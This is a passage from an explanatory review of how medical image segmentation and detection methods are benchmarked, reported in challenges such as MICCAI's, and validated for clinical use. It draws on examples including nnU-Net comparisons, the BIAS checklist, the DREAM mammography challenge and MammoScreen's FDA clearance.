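| AMOS (abdominal organs) | 360 | 4.74 | 4.77 |

Isensee and colleagues recommend ACDC, KiTS and AMOS. The last column makes the case for ACDC look weak, because ACDC's high ratio comes almost entirely from Auto3DSeg's three configurations, two of which did very badly there. The ratio is also a stricter test than a paired comparison, because a fold with difficult scans lowers every method's score. This drop increases the variation between folds but cancels out when researchers subtract one method's scores from another's.

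The researchers who ran this benchmark also develop nnU-Net, and they ran 16 of the 19 configurations inside it. They point out that a convolutional network was also the best of the three tested in Auto3DSeg, so the advantage of such networks was probably not due only to nnU-Net.

### What later benchmarks found

Mohammadi Kazaj, Baj and colleagues (2025) at the University Hospital of Bern reached similar conclusions in *From Claims to Evidence*. They trained convolutional, Transformer and Mamba networks on six data sets, preparing the images the same way for each network. Most differences among the best three networks, one of which used Mamba, were not statistically significant, but the Mamba-based networks took roughly 5 to 20 times as long to train as nnU-Net. The lack of significant differences is weak evidence that the networks are equally good, since one test set had only 12 scans.

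Tang, Dong and colleagues (2025) compared 100 variants of the U-Net with the original on 28 data sets of 2D images in *U-Bench*. They trained the networks on 20 data sets and kept the other eight to test them on images from unfamiliar sources. Over 80% of the variants were not significantly better than the U-Net on familiar sources, but improvements were larger and more often significant on unfamiliar ones. This is a good reason to include images from unfamiliar sources in any comparison. Tang and colleagues suggest that newer networks generalise better because they can relate distant parts of an image. Their experiment cannot confirm this, because they used each variant's official settings, including pretrained weights where available, so some variants may owe their advantage to pretraining.

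The finding that Transformers lag behind did not last. The German Cancer Research Center group that ran the 2024 benchmark first confirmed it. In *Primus*, Wald, Roy and colleagues (2025) trained nine well-known Transformer networks the same way as nnU-Net, and none beat it on kidney scans. When they removed the Transformer parts, six of the nine networks lost less than 3% in Dice score, and some improved.

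Wald and colleagues then designed networks that rely on their Transformer. For the second version, PrimusV2, they rejected a design with a slightly higher score because it did almost as well without the Transformer. Removing the Transformer from the version they kept cost five Dice points. They developed their networks on four data sets and added five untouched ones for the final test. Their published scores average as follows:

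| Network | Four development data sets | Five new data sets |
|---|---|---|
| Original nnU-Net | 0.863 | 0.763 |
| nnU-Net with residual connections (large) | 0.878 | 0.764 |
| MedNeXt | 0.880 | 0.767 |
| PrimusV2 (medium) | 0.879 | 0.763 |

PrimusV2 matches the best convolutional networks fairly well in both columns. But its lead over the original nnU-Net, 0.016 on the development data sets, disappears on the new ones, as does most of the other two networks' lead. Researchers may have fitted all three designs to data sets that the field uses constantly, or the new data sets may be worse at separating methods. The averages don't show which explanation is right, but the problem would have gone unnoticed without the five new data sets.

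Pretraining has since become a main source of both improvements and unequal comparisons. In *MedNeXt-v2*, Roy, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2025) reviewed 11 projects that had pretrained segmentation networks on large collections of scans. Nine had not first checked whether their network was a good choice, and only four had compared the result with other pretrained networks. Beating a network trained from scratch shows that pretraining helps, but not that the new way of pretraining is better than existing ones.

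In *nnFoundation*, a pretrained network beat nnU-Net by an average of 0.019 to 0.062 across 34 data sets in four comparisons with a small computing budget. The researchers calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole data sets, which suits a claim about how a method will perform on new problems.

### Why a win rarely identifies the cause

Auto3DSeg won the 2023 kidney tumour challenge, but its default version later lost to the original nnU-Net on the same kind of data. The winning entry probably owed much of its success to tuning and computing power that the default version lacks. Challenge entries combine dozens of such choices, and teams make different ones, so readers cannot tell from a ranking which choice mattered.

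*Why is the winner the best?* (Eisenmann, Reinke and colleagues, 2023) surveyed participants in 80 tasks from 35 challenges held in 2021, before they knew their rank, and recorded over 100 details of their algorithms and working methods. Eight factors differed significantly between winners and others, including the type of network and the time spent preparing the data. However, if 100 factors had no effect, about five would still appear significant by chance. After the researchers corrected for this, none of the eight remained significant. The analysis included only 22 winners, so it could easily have missed real effects.

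In a separate survey of 38 winners, all had trained on altered copies of the images, for example rotated ones, and 97% had preprocessed the images. But 85% of participants overall did each of these things, so neither explains much about who won. Winners spent 10% of their development time analysing failures, twice the share of other teams. That may have helped them win, or they may have had more time.

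The algorithm that wins a challenge does not always improve on earlier methods. According to the organisers, 43% of the winning algorithms beat the previous state of the art, and 11% of the tasks were essentially solved. Some organisers received entries whose scores differed only in the fourth decimal place.

### Reusing public test sets

A test set gradually loses its value as researchers use it to choose between methods. Suppose 100 groups each try a useless change to a network and test it on the 62 patients from the first example. About 26 of them will see an improvement of at least 0.01 by chance. If only those groups publish, the literature will contain about 26 improvements and no failures, even though each group used the test set only once.

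Hiding the test images slows this process but doesn't stop it when a challenge allows many submissions. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) describes how Kaggle deals with this by showing teams their scores on a public part of the test set during a competition and basing the final ranking on a private part. As an example of heavy reuse, the paper cites an abstract-reasoning competition whose organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden problems by 2024.

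Evidence from large benchmarks is more reassuring than the theory. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) cites an analysis of over 100 Kaggle competitions that found little severe overfitting. Researchers have also built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two heavily used collections of everyday photographs. The networks' accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and 11% to 14% on ImageNet, but their ranking hardly changed. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes most of the drop in accuracy to differences between the old and new images.

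Medical researchers should not rely on this too much, since their test sets are far smaller and the leads they report are tiny. *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (2026) examines one entry in a challenge whose public test set had 103 images. Changes that raised the public score by more than about 0.01 tended to help on the private set too, but changes with smaller gains did not. A public gain of 0.003 had only a 60% to 70% chance of being a real improvement. This is a single entry, but we would expect the same pattern from the calculations above.

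### A protocol for a fair comparison

Suppose a team has added a new component to a network that outlines liver tumours. It could test the component as follows:

1. *Fix the smallest difference worth having.* Before training anything, the team writes down its metric, its data sets and the smallest improvement that would justify the extra computing. If this is a Dice score of 0.01, the team subtracts 0.01 from the observed lead before using the false-claim formula. With the values from the first example, a lead of 0.02 on about 400 cases then gives a probability of 5% that the true improvement is 0.01 or less.
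2. *Plan the number of cases.* If the true lead is 0.02, the team has only an even chance of observing a lead that large. For an 80% chance of passing the test in step 1, it needs about 920 cases.
3. *Choose strong and simple baselines.* The strong one should be a well-configured standard method of similar size, such as a recent nnU-Net. A very simple one can reveal a flawed data set, like the program that recognised brain tumours from file details alone. *Deep Learning for BioImaging* (2026) proposes brightness statistics and untrained networks for this purpose in microscopy.
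4. *Tune all methods equally.* Each method gets the same training data, pretraining, GPU hours and number of trial settings, and the team chooses between settings on the tuning set. In the survey by Eisenmann, Reinke and colleagues (2022), in *Biomedical image analysis competitions*, participants typically tried ten combinations of settings. With the same spread of scores as in the earlier example of repeated challenge submissions, picking the best of ten on the test set would inflate the score by about 0.015, which is more than the typical lead in the MICCAI papers.
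5. *Run an ablation.* The team removes the new component and trains the network again with everything else unchanged. If the component makes the network larger, the team should also try an ordinary component of the same size in its place.
6. *Repeat the training.* The team trains the new method and the strongest baseline several times each, and reports all the runs instead of the best one.
7. *Test once and in pairs.* The team runs both methods on the same untouched cases, averages each method's runs on each patient, and applies a paired test to the differences. It reports the average difference with a confidence interval and publishes the score for every case.
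8. *Use several data sets.* At least one should come from a hospital that supplied no training data, and some should have played no part in development. If two methods are equally good, one of them has a 12.5% chance of winning on all three of three data sets, but only a 3% chance of winning on all five of five. A team with the usual three data sets can therefore make a claim about those three, but has little basis for claiming that its method is better in general.

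## Registering the design and reporting the results

Readers can judge a comparison only if the organisers describe how they ran it. Maier-Hein and colleagues (2018) found that, for the median task, organisers had published 62% of the 53 details a reader might need. Half of the tasks fell between 51% and 72%, and the lowest figure was 21%. An early version of the study gave a median of 64%, which is why both figures appear in later papers.

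Organisers nearly always published basic facts, such as the name of the challenge and the type of problem. But 43% of the 53 items were missing for more than half of the tasks. Challenges with only a website were much less well documented than those with a paper.

### How the BIAS checklist came about

A working group of MICCAI's board founded the BIAS initiative to close these gaps. Its model was CONSORT, a checklist for reports of randomised trials that journals such as *The Lancet* require authors to submit with their papers. Maier-Hein and colleagues developed the challenge checklist in four stages:

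1. They started from the 53 items of the 2018 study, which 49 scientists had compiled on the basis of Jannin's validation model.
2. MICCAI tried out a shorter list on people who wanted to run a challenge at its 2018 and 2019 conferences. They had to fill in at least 90% of 40 essential items before the conference would consider their proposal.
3. The working group revised the list to 48 items and polled the guideline's co-authors. For each item, they stated whether they agreed with its name and explanation, and whether it was essential, desirable or dispensable.
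4. The group dealt with the comments and settled the remaining disagreements in a conference call.

The final checklist has 42 numbered items. Some have several parts, so there are 79 entries to fill in.

In the trial, the median proposal was complete and the least complete reached 94%. Organisers can therefore supply the information before a challenge starts, but the trial does not show that they would do so voluntarily, because proposals below 90% complete were inadmissible. The poll was also small, since the guideline has only 14 authors. By comparison, 72 people completed both survey rounds for the 2024 update of CLAIM, the checklist for papers on AI in medical imaging. Reinke and colleagues are now updating BIAS through an international Delphi process. They plan to add items on access to the data, the reasons for choosing a licence, patients' characteristics and fairness.

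Researchers submit the checklist with the challenge paper, noting the page on which each item appears. Reviewers can then ask for any information marked "n/a". A challenge with several tasks needs a separate checklist for each task, or one checklist with separate entries where the tasks differ.

### What each part lets a reader check

The first four items cover the title, abstract, keywords and introduction. The rest of the checklist, published as *Appendix A* of the guideline, follows the course of a challenge.

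The items on *organisation* (5 to 16) help readers judge whether the teams competed on equal terms. Organisers state which outside training data they allowed, whether a person could help the algorithm, who sponsored the challenge and how often teams could test their entries beforehand. Only 5% of tasks up to 2016 had information on such trial runs. Organisers also explain who can become a co-author of the challenge paper. If every team qualifies, some may enter an arbitrary method just to be named on a widely cited paper, and ranking above them is little evidence that an algorithm is good.

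Under *mission* (17 to 23), organisers describe the medical application, the target and challenge cohorts, and the aim. Readers can then check whether the metrics fit the aim. One example aim in the checklist is to find an algorithm that outlines the liver in under a minute, with an error no larger than the disagreement between experts. If organisers with this aim ranked teams by Dice score alone, an algorithm that took an hour could win.

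The *data* items (24 to 28) cover the scanners, the hospitals, the annotators, the number of cases and what counts as a case, such as a patient or a single image. Organisers should also estimate the errors in the reference. Up to 2016, organisers named the scanner or other device for 25% of tasks, named the hospitals for 44% and discussed possible errors in the reference for 28%.

The items on *assessment* (29 to 31) cover the metrics, the ranking and the statistics. With this information and the scores, a reader can recalculate the ranking. Only 39% of tasks had a published final ranking, so it is less alarming that organisers had described their ranking method for just 36%. Statistical tests are a clearer gap, because information about them was available for only 6% of tasks.

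Under *outcome* (32 to 36), organisers report how many teams registered, how many sent valid entries and how many the paper covers. If 40 teams registered, 15 sent valid entries and the paper covers 8, readers can look for the reason. Organisers also report each team's method, scores and number of submissions on the test set, because repeated attempts can inflate a score.

In the *discussion* (37 to 42), organisers state whether the algorithms solve the problem. It might count as solved if, for instance, the algorithms' errors are no larger than the differences between experts. Organisers also analyse the cases on which most algorithms did badly. A hospital with many such patients would have reason to be cautious, even if the average score were good.

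### Vague and adequate entries

An organiser can fill in an item without giving readers anything they can check. The table shows two ways of completing four of the items for a hypothetical liver tumour challenge with 70 test cases.

| Item | Vague entry | Adequate entry |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators (26) | Experienced radiologists outlined the tumours. | Three radiologists with 6, 9 and 14 years of experience in abdominal CT each outlined every test case independently, following the attached instructions. A majority vote on each voxel produced the reference. |
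| Missing results (30b) | Missing results incur a penalty. | A case without a result gets a Dice score of 0. If a program crashes, the organisers run it once more. |
| Ranking method (30a) | The Dice score determines the ranking. | The organisers average each team's Dice scores over all 70 cases and order the averages. Teams with the same average to three decimal places share the better rank. |
| Access to test labels (15) | The test labels are confidential. | The three radiologists and one data manager have had access since March. They may not enter, advise a team or annotate extra training data. Nobody else gets access before the deadline. |

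A reader cannot tell from the vague entry on annotators whether the reference reflects one person's habits. The vague entry on missing results could mean that a missing result scores 0, or that it incurs only a small deduction, which would make it worthwhile to skip hard cases. "The Dice score determines the ranking" could refer to the mean, the median or the average rank. Even with a promise of confidentiality, an annotator could work in the same laboratory as a competing team.

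### Publishing the design in advance

Even an adequate description is less reassuring if the organisers wrote it after seeing the results. In the earlier example with five liver scans, algorithm B won by the mean and algorithm A by the median. An organiser who preferred A could choose the median afterwards and report it in full. DKFZ's *Biomedical Image Analysis ChallengeS (BIAS) Initiative* page names such retrospective tuning as one of the abuses that led MICCAI to introduce challenge registration in 2020. The idea comes from clinical trials, which researchers have to register before they start.

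MICCAI's *Call for Challenges* for 2026 sets out the current procedure:

1. Organisers fill in an online form based on the BIAS items, which produces a design document. For 2026, the deadline was 9 January.
2. Reviewers comment on the proposal. Organisers received the first comments by 6 February, had until 20 February to revise their designs, and learned the final decision by 13 March.
3. MICCAI's challenge group publishes each accepted design on Zenodo, an open repository that gives every document a permanent identifier.
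4. Organisers who want to change something, such as a metric, must justify and document the change and get MICCAI's approval. Zenodo keeps the earlier version, so anyone can compare the two.

In the first year, 2020, MICCAI registered 28 designs in April, and organisers had changed eight of them by June. Maier-Hein and colleagues report that most of the changes concerned the schedule and attribute these to the COVID-19 pandemic. Organisers therefore do use the procedure, but the figures don't include unreported changes, and 2020 was not a typical year.

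Organisers now publish their designs well before the competition. The second version of *Ischemic Stroke Lesion Segmentation Challenge (ISLES) 2026* (2026), a competition on outlining stroke damage in about 2,000 brain scans, is dated 29 April on Zenodo, five months before the conference. The design file for *The Federated Tumor Segmentation Challenge 2027* (2026) dates from the same month, more than a year before that competition. MICCAI offers reviews this early because annotating a large dataset can take longer than the few months between acceptance and launch.

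### A design document from 2026

EndoVis' *Endoscopic Vision Challenge 2026* is an 85-page design for six competitions on endoscopy and keyhole surgery. The published copy is a revision, with a first-page note that the changes are in red. The first task, RARE2026, repeats the competition on early cancer in Barrett's oesophagus.

Several entries are clear and useful. The test set has 23,216 images without early cancer and 3,200 with it, so about 12% show cancer. Because cancer is much rarer in practice, the organisers planned to draw samples with one cancer image per 100 others. They would rank the teams by positive predictive value (PPV) at the cutoff where a program finds 90% of the cancers. Readers can use these figures to work out how much the sampling affects PPV. If a program wrongly flags 5% of the harmless images at that cutoff, its PPV is 71% on the full test set but only 15% in the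 samples. The organisers also explain that they chose the metric because a missed cancer may go untreated and a false alarm leads to unnecessary tests.

The four items from the table above are less satisfactory:

- *Annotators.* At least one assessor labelled each training image and consulted a second when in doubt. All had at least four years of clinical experience. The total number of assessors is missing, and the organisers considered written instructions unnecessary.
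- *Missing results.* According to one entry, any missing result sets a team's score to 0. According to another, the platform rejects an incomplete submission and the team has to correct it.
- *Ranking method.* The organisers would repeat the sampling 1,000 times. They then take the median of the 1,000 values in one place and the average in another.
- *Access to test labels.* Only organisers from two named institutions would have access. The entry does not include the number of people or the date from which they had it, although colleagues from the same institutions could enter the competition without being eligible for awards.

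The mean and the median of 1,000 such values will usually be close, so that contradiction is unlikely to decide the winner. The contradiction about missing results could matter more, because a team whose program crashes on a single image comes last under the first rule but gets another try under the second. The registered design allows either decision, so it does not restrict the organisers here.

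Two statistical entries would not work as written. The organisers planned to compare teams with Wilcoxon tests on the score for each case, but a case is a single image, and PPV at 90% sensitivity can only be calculated for a set of images. They also expected no errors in the test labels because the labels are based on pathology. But an image is labelled harmless if no lesion was visible and all random biopsies were negative, and random biopsies can miss a small cancer.

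Other entries look like slips. The description of the challenge cohort names the endoscopists instead of the patients, the entry for the aim only repeats what the algorithm should look for, and the start of the final test phase is listed as September 2025, a year too early. RARE2026 does have better test data than many challenges, with images from 12 medical centres and labels confirmed by biopsies or removed tissue. But the mistakes remained after peer review and a revision.

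### Peer review and lighthouse challenges

MICCAI selects proposals for their likely impact, their relevance to its members, and the quality and novelty of the design. It may ask organisers to revise a proposal or merge it with a similar one. It rejects a proposal without review if the design document is incomplete. In 2026, organisers got their first comments four weeks after the deadline, which gives reviewers little time if many proposals resemble the one from EndoVis.

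The form has also grown since 2020. In the 2026 version, MICCAI added fields for the role of doctors on the organising team and the share of previously unpublished images. Organisers should ideally give the ranking method as pseudocode, a step-by-step description similar to a computer program, which would have exposed the conflict between mean and median in RARE2026. The single item on statistics has become several, including the precision of each score, the stability of the ranking and tests of the differences between teams. However, only the general overview of the statistics has the asterisk that seems to mark compulsory fields.

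A few competitions go through a stricter procedure. In a call for proposals, MICCAI (2023) noted that its conferences had been hosting more than 35 challenges a year, which spread participants and resources thinly. From 2025, it therefore selected a small number of "lighthouse challenges" for special recognition and funding. They must meet these conditions:

- The data come from several institutions.
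- Some of the organisers have run a challenge before.
- Teams submit their algorithms in containers.
- The organisers publish the scoring code before the start.
- The test set contains no public data.
- The report on the results follows BIAS.

The main difference from the ordinary procedure is that reviewers look at the data. For the lighthouse challenge *The Brain Tumor Segmentation (BraTS) Cluster of Challenges*, the organisers agreed to send MICCAI's challenge chairs the full annotation instructions and a few annotated scans with the proposal, and to give them access to the data at least three months before the challenge opened. Reviewers can therefore check the quality of the tumour outlines, instead of only reading that experts drew them, as they would in an ordinary proposal.

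For some of the 12 tasks, the BraTS organisers also planned to have several experts independently annotate part of the test set. Readers could then compare the algorithms' errors with the differences between experts. The stricter procedure for lighthouse status may have encouraged this plan, because applicants had to propose a way to estimate the error rate of their annotations.

The conditions do not address some problems. They set no minimum number of test cases or annotators, and they allow organisers to reuse a private test set. BraTS, for example, had used parts of its private test set in earlier editions.

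### Whether reporting has improved

The main evidence on recent challenges comes from Reinke and colleagues' study of tasks from 2018 to 2023. They found that only 19% of tasks had a sufficient description of how organisers had divided the data, and 74% had no information on how much annotators differed from each other or from their own earlier work.

Patients were also poorly described. Half of the tasks lacked inclusion criteria, only 30% included the numbers of men and women, and only 5% included a detailed age distribution. A doctor would struggle to judge from this whether the test patients resembled their own.

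Some items have a rough counterpart in the 2018 study:

| Information available | Tasks up to 2016 | Tasks from 2018 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner or other device | 25% | 57% |
| Ethics approval | 32% | 65% of tasks to which it applied |
| Instructions for annotators | 34% | 40% |
| Division into training and test cases | 18% | 19% |
| Terms for using the data | 60% | 59% |
| Errors or disagreement in the reference | 28% | 26% |
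| Annotators' expertise | 81% | 73% |

These rows should not be read as trends, because the two studies used different criteria. The earlier study counted any available information, whereas Reinke and colleagues distinguished full from partial descriptions. The 40% for annotation instructions includes only full descriptions, so the real improvement may be larger. In the row on errors, the earlier study accepted a general remark about possible mistakes, but the later one required a measure of disagreement.

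The sources also changed. Reinke and colleagues took 23% of their information from registered design documents, which did not exist for the older challenges. Better figures may therefore reflect the form that organisers now fill in rather than better papers, though this still helps a reader who needs to know which scanner was used. The kinds of problems also differ, with much less segmentation in the later study.

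The 62% and 19% figures are even less comparable. The first is the share of 53 items published for a typical task, and the second is the share of tasks for which one particular item was published. A task could have 90% of the items and still lack a description of the data split.

Neither study tests whether registration works. The later study combines competitions from before and after 2020, and about a third of them took place outside MICCAI. A better test would score registered and unregistered challenges from the same years on the same items.

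It found that only 40% of the peer-reviewed challenges used the licence that the conference chairs had approved, which is direct evidence that organisers don't always keep to their designs. The result is not encouraging, because a licence is a single line that is easy to keep to and check, though organisers may take more care over metrics and rankings, which competitors watch closely. In 2018, Maier-Hein and colleagues had warned that checking whether organisers carry out their designs takes considerable resources and that nobody was doing it. The 2026 form at least instructs organisers to report a change of licence to MICCAI.

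### Checklists for other studies

BIAS is meant for competitions. A team that writes its own paper about its entry, or tests a program in a hospital, needs a different checklist. The right one depends on the question, as the liver-tumour tool shows:

| Study of the tool | Checklist |
|---|---|
| An open competition compares it with other tools | BIAS (2020) |
| Its developers describe how they built and tested it | CLAIM (2024 update) |
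| Researchers use scans and blood values to predict whether the tumour will return | TRIPOD+AI (2024) |
| Researchers measure how accurately it detects tumours in patients who might have one | STARD-AI (2025) |
| Doctors treat randomly chosen patients with and without its help | CONSORT-AI (2020) |

The categories overlap. A paper on a network that predicts tumour recurrence from CT scans could use both CLAIM and TRIPOD+AI. In that case, it makes sense to start with the checklist the journal requires and add any items found only in the other.

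More specialised checklists keep appearing. *REporting checklist for FoundatIon and large laNguagE models (REFINE)* (2026) covers medical studies of foundation models and language models, including those that work with images. *PRIME 2.0*, by Kagiyama, Tokodi and colleagues (2026), provides an updated checklist for AI in heart imaging. Both checklists came from Delphi processes. They can include details that a general checklist would miss, but authors now have to find out which of many checklists applies to their study.

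Publishing a suitable checklist does not ensure that authors follow it. CLAIM has included measures of statistical uncertainty since its first version in 2020, yet nearly all segmentation papers from the 2023 MICCAI conference lacked confidence intervals. This is only indirect evidence about CLAIM, because many of those authors may never have used it.

### Complete reports of bad designs

An organiser could complete all 79 entries of the BIAS checklist and still run a badly designed competition. Suppose one radiologist outlines the tumours in ten test scans, most of the tumours are tiny, and the organisers rank the teams by mean Dice score. They could report all of this accurately. The checklist has an entry for the reason behind the number of cases, but saying that no more were available is a complete answer. The 2026 form also includes "No policy defined" among its preset answers about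 training data.

The checklist itself shows that a form can easily contain nonsense. One of its two sample aims is to find an algorithm that detects lung tumours in mammograms, which show the breast. The same example was still on MICCAI's form in 2026, although hundreds of organisers and reviewers had presumably seen it.

Maier-Hein and colleagues present BIAS as a first step and do not claim that it makes a design valid. It is useful because it gives others the information they need to judge a design. A reader who learns that a ranking was based on ten scans and one annotator can disregard that ranking. Because the RARE2026 design is public, readers can criticize its contradictions, and a team could have asked about them before submitting its program.

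One drawback of registration is that organisers may discover halfway through a challenge that their ranking rule is flawed. They can then follow the registered design and risk naming the wrong winner, or change the rule and risk appearing to favour someone. A reasonable solution is to publish both rankings, with the registered one first, and explain the flaw so that any team that loses first place under the new rule can see why.

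In their 2018 study, Maier-Hein and colleagues proposed going beyond reporting by having scientific societies certify challenges according to the quality of their design and data, much as medical researchers rank a randomised trial above a report on a single patient. In their questionnaire, 71% of participants agreed that challenges needed more quality control. The lighthouse programme is a limited version of this idea, since it covers few challenges and has no grades between "lighthouse" and "ordinary".

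An easier safeguard is to publish every team's score on every test case. Other researchers could then re-rank the teams with a better rule, count the failures or leave out cases with a doubtful reference. BIAS allows organisers to report only averages, with a measure of how much the scores vary. A future version of the checklist could require the individual scores, at least for challenges where publishing them would not reveal the hidden answers.

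## Judging what a published score means for patients

A good score on a test set means an algorithm's results resembled the reference answers for those images. Patients benefit only if doctors use the algorithm, it leads them to make better decisions, and those decisions improve health. Researchers can check this in five further steps, which the table applies to the hospital's liver-tumour tool.

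| Step | What happens | What it can show that the step before cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Testing at other hospitals | Researchers run the finished tool on scans from hospitals that supplied no training data | Whether the score depends on one hospital's scanners and patients |
| Comparison with clinicians | Radiologists outline the same tumours | Whether the score is good by current standards |
| Reader study | Surgeons plan the same operations with and without the tool | Whether doctors use the outlines well, since they may ignore a correct one or trust a wrong one |
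| Prospective trial | Surgeons use the tool on new patients, ideally with chance deciding who gets it | Whether patients do better in ordinary care |
| Monitoring in use | The hospital keeps checking results after buying the tool | Whether the benefit lasts when scanners, software or patients change |

Reinke and colleagues note that few algorithms have reached clinical use, and blame a lack of rigorous testing under real conditions.

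### The Digital Mammography DREAM Challenge

The winner of one breast-screening challenge did reach the clinic. American radiologists call back 9% to 10% of screened women for further imaging, and only 4% to 5% of those women have cancer. *Evaluation of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Assessment to Interpret Screening Mammograms* (Schaffter, Buist and colleagues, 2020) describes the 2016–2017 competition, which tested whether algorithms could do better.

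The organisers had mammograms of 85,580 women from Kaiser Permanente Washington, an American healthcare provider. About 1.1% of the women had cancer, as in ordinary screening, because the organisers did not add cancer cases. Each algorithm estimated how likely a woman was to be diagnosed with breast cancer within 12 months. Teams never saw the images. They submitted their algorithms in software containers, which the organisers ran for both training and testing, and could get at most nine scores on the tuning set. More than 1,100 people in 126 teams took part, and 31 teams entered the final test on 25,657 women, of whom 283 had cancer.

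A mammogram counted as showing cancer if a biopsy found cancer within a year. This reference is much better than a radiologist's opinion of the same image, but it slightly favours the radiologists over the algorithm. Doctors take a biopsy only when something looks suspicious, so a tumour that only the algorithm noticed would count as a false alarm if it caused no symptoms that year.

The best algorithm had an AUROC of 0.858. The radiologists made yes-or-no decisions, so Schaffter and colleagues compared it with them by setting its cutoff to find the same share of cancers as the radiologists did. The researchers then tested the 20 best entries on data from 68,008 Swedish women.

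| | American women | Swedish women |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (the same for all) | 85.9% | 77.1% |
| Specificity of the best algorithm | 66.3% | 88.0% |
| Specificity of eight algorithms combined | 76.1% | 92.5% |
| Specificity of one radiologist | 90.5% | 96.7% |
| Specificity of the eight algorithms plus the radiologist's decision | 92.0% | 98.5% |

Among 1,000 American women, about 11 would have cancer, and the radiologists and the best algorithm would each find 9 of them. But the algorithm would raise 333 false alarms, compared with 94 for the radiologists.

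The winner's AUROC rose to 0.903 in the external test in Sweden instead of showing the usual drop, although the organisers' training data came only from the United States. Schaffter and colleagues suspect that the Swedish cancers were easier to find because Swedish women go longer between screenings. A score can therefore improve at a new hospital even if the algorithm is no better suited to it. The comparison with radiologists on the same women is more informative, and the radiologists still performed better.

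The improvement in the last row of the table comes from a formula that merged the radiologist's recorded decision with the algorithms' scores afterwards. Schaffter and colleagues estimate that such a combination could spare over half a million American women a year unnecessary tests. But no radiologist saw an algorithm's output, so nobody knows how radiologists would have reacted to it. The improvement also disappeared when the organisers used the joint decision of two Swedish radiologists, whose specificity was 98.5% without the algorithms and 98.1% with them.

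### From the winning entry to MammoScreen

The winning team came from Therapixel, a French company. Therapixel says it turned the winning algorithm into MammoScreen, a program that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram and scores them from 1 to 10. To sell it in the United States, the company needed clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database, the agency received the application in October 2019 and cleared the program in March 2020. To get 510(k) clearance, a company must show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, in this case a program called Transpara.

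MammoScreen is meant to help radiologists, so Therapixel had to test it with them. Fourteen radiologists each read 240 mammograms, half with the program and half without. After a break, they read the same mammograms again with the two halves swapped, according to *Improving Breast Cancer Detection Accuracy of Mammography* (2020). This design compares each radiologist's performance with and without the program on the same cases.

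The radiologists' average AUROC rose from 0.769 to 0.798 (p = 0.035). They took 64 seconds per case with the program and 58 without it.

The public summary of the application, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces, also shows how much an AUROC depends on the cases. MammoScreen alone scored 0.786 on the 240 cases but 0.883 on a larger set. In Transpara's own study, which also had 14 radiologists and 240 cases, the radiologists scored 0.866 without AI help. They were probably not that much better than Therapixel's 14, so Transpara's cases must have been easier. Buyers who compare two products by the AUROCs in their summaries may therefore mistake easier test cases for a better product.

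A reader study also differs from routine practice because researchers have to add cancer cases. Radiologists who know this may look harder or call more women back.

### Results in routine screening

Software that can find tumours does not always help radiologists find them, and regulatory approval has not always led to better screening. The FDA approved an earlier generation of mammography software, known as computer-aided detection, in 1998. The review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer imaging* reports that some radiologists performed worse with the software and called back more women. A later study found no evidence that it significantly improved screening, and by then it was costing an estimated $400 million a year.

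Newer programs have done better. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports on PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women at 12 screening sites between 2021 and 2023. Two radiologists read each mammogram, with AI support for 260,739 of the women.

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 6.7 | 5.7 |
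| Women called back | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Women called back who did not have cancer | 30.7 | 32.6 |

The number of cancers found increased by 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). This is stronger evidence of usefulness than any AUROC, because the radiologists were making real decisions about real patients. However, they chose when to use the program. If they tended to open it for mammograms that already worried them, the AI group would contain more cancers for that reason alone. Statistical adjustment can reduce this problem, but a randomised trial would avoid it.

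Finding more cancers may not save lives, since some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. Only a large trial with years of follow-up could show whether it saves lives, and the software would probably have changed by then.

Small numbers also make monitoring difficult. Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 women a year and expects to find 67 cancers. After a software update it finds 57, which matches the detection rate of PRAIM's radiologists working without AI. Even if nothing had changed, the clinic would find 57 or fewer in about 12% of years. The share of women the program flags is a better early warning because it involves far more women and needs no follow-up. A sudden change in that share can reveal a new scanner setting within weeks, but it can't show whether the flags are correct.

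### What regulators ask for

The FDA's rule for software like MammoScreen asks for much more than a challenge does. The manufacturer has to:

- write down its test protocol in advance;
- measure how well the program works alone, including how well it locates its findings;
- show that the intended users perform better with it;
- use test patients who resemble the typical patient population, adding extra cases only so that important subgroups are large enough;
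- list situations in which the program may fail.

The subgroups must be large enough for the manufacturer to estimate performance in each one with a confidence interval, which is demanding. If a subgroup contains 40 cancers and the program finds 34, its sensitivity is 85%, but the interval runs from 71% to 93%. The FDA requires such intervals when companies submit AI devices, according to *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026), the large study of confidence intervals. Most of the MICCAI papers discussed earlier would not meet this requirement.

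Subgroup results matter to hospitals because a program's performance can differ between manufacturers' machines, as MammoScreen's 2020 summary shows. At the level of the whole mammogram, the program did about equally well on images from two manufacturers' machines, with AUROCs of 0.868 for Hologic and 0.887 for GE. But when it also had to mark the correct location of a soft-tissue lesion, the figures were 0.837 for Hologic and 0.900 for GE.

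Later versions of a program can need less evidence. The FDA (2026) summary for MammoScreen 5 describes a test of the program alone on 9,789 patients. There was no new reader study because the algorithm had not changed and the company only wanted to add new combinations of images. AUROCs for whole mammograms ranged from 0.864 to 0.951, each reported with a confidence interval.

According to the summary, success required the interval for the difference between new and old uses to lie above zero, but several intervals start slightly below it. The company probably meant that the new uses should not be worse by more than a small margin, as in 2020, when it allowed a drop of 0.03. The summary also leaves 2,701 patients unaccounted for, since the three age groups add up to only 7,088.

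In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to support their claims with a clinical evaluation and to keep collecting data after a product goes on sale. The AI Act also requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state its accuracy and the metrics used. Neither law sets a minimum Dice score or AUROC, so the manufacturer has to argue that its results are good enough for the intended use.

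### General models that answer questions about images

General AI models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini can also answer questions about medical images. Researchers call them vision-language models and usually score them by the share of questions they answer correctly. But if the answer to most questions like "Is there a fracture?" is yes, a model can score well without using the image.

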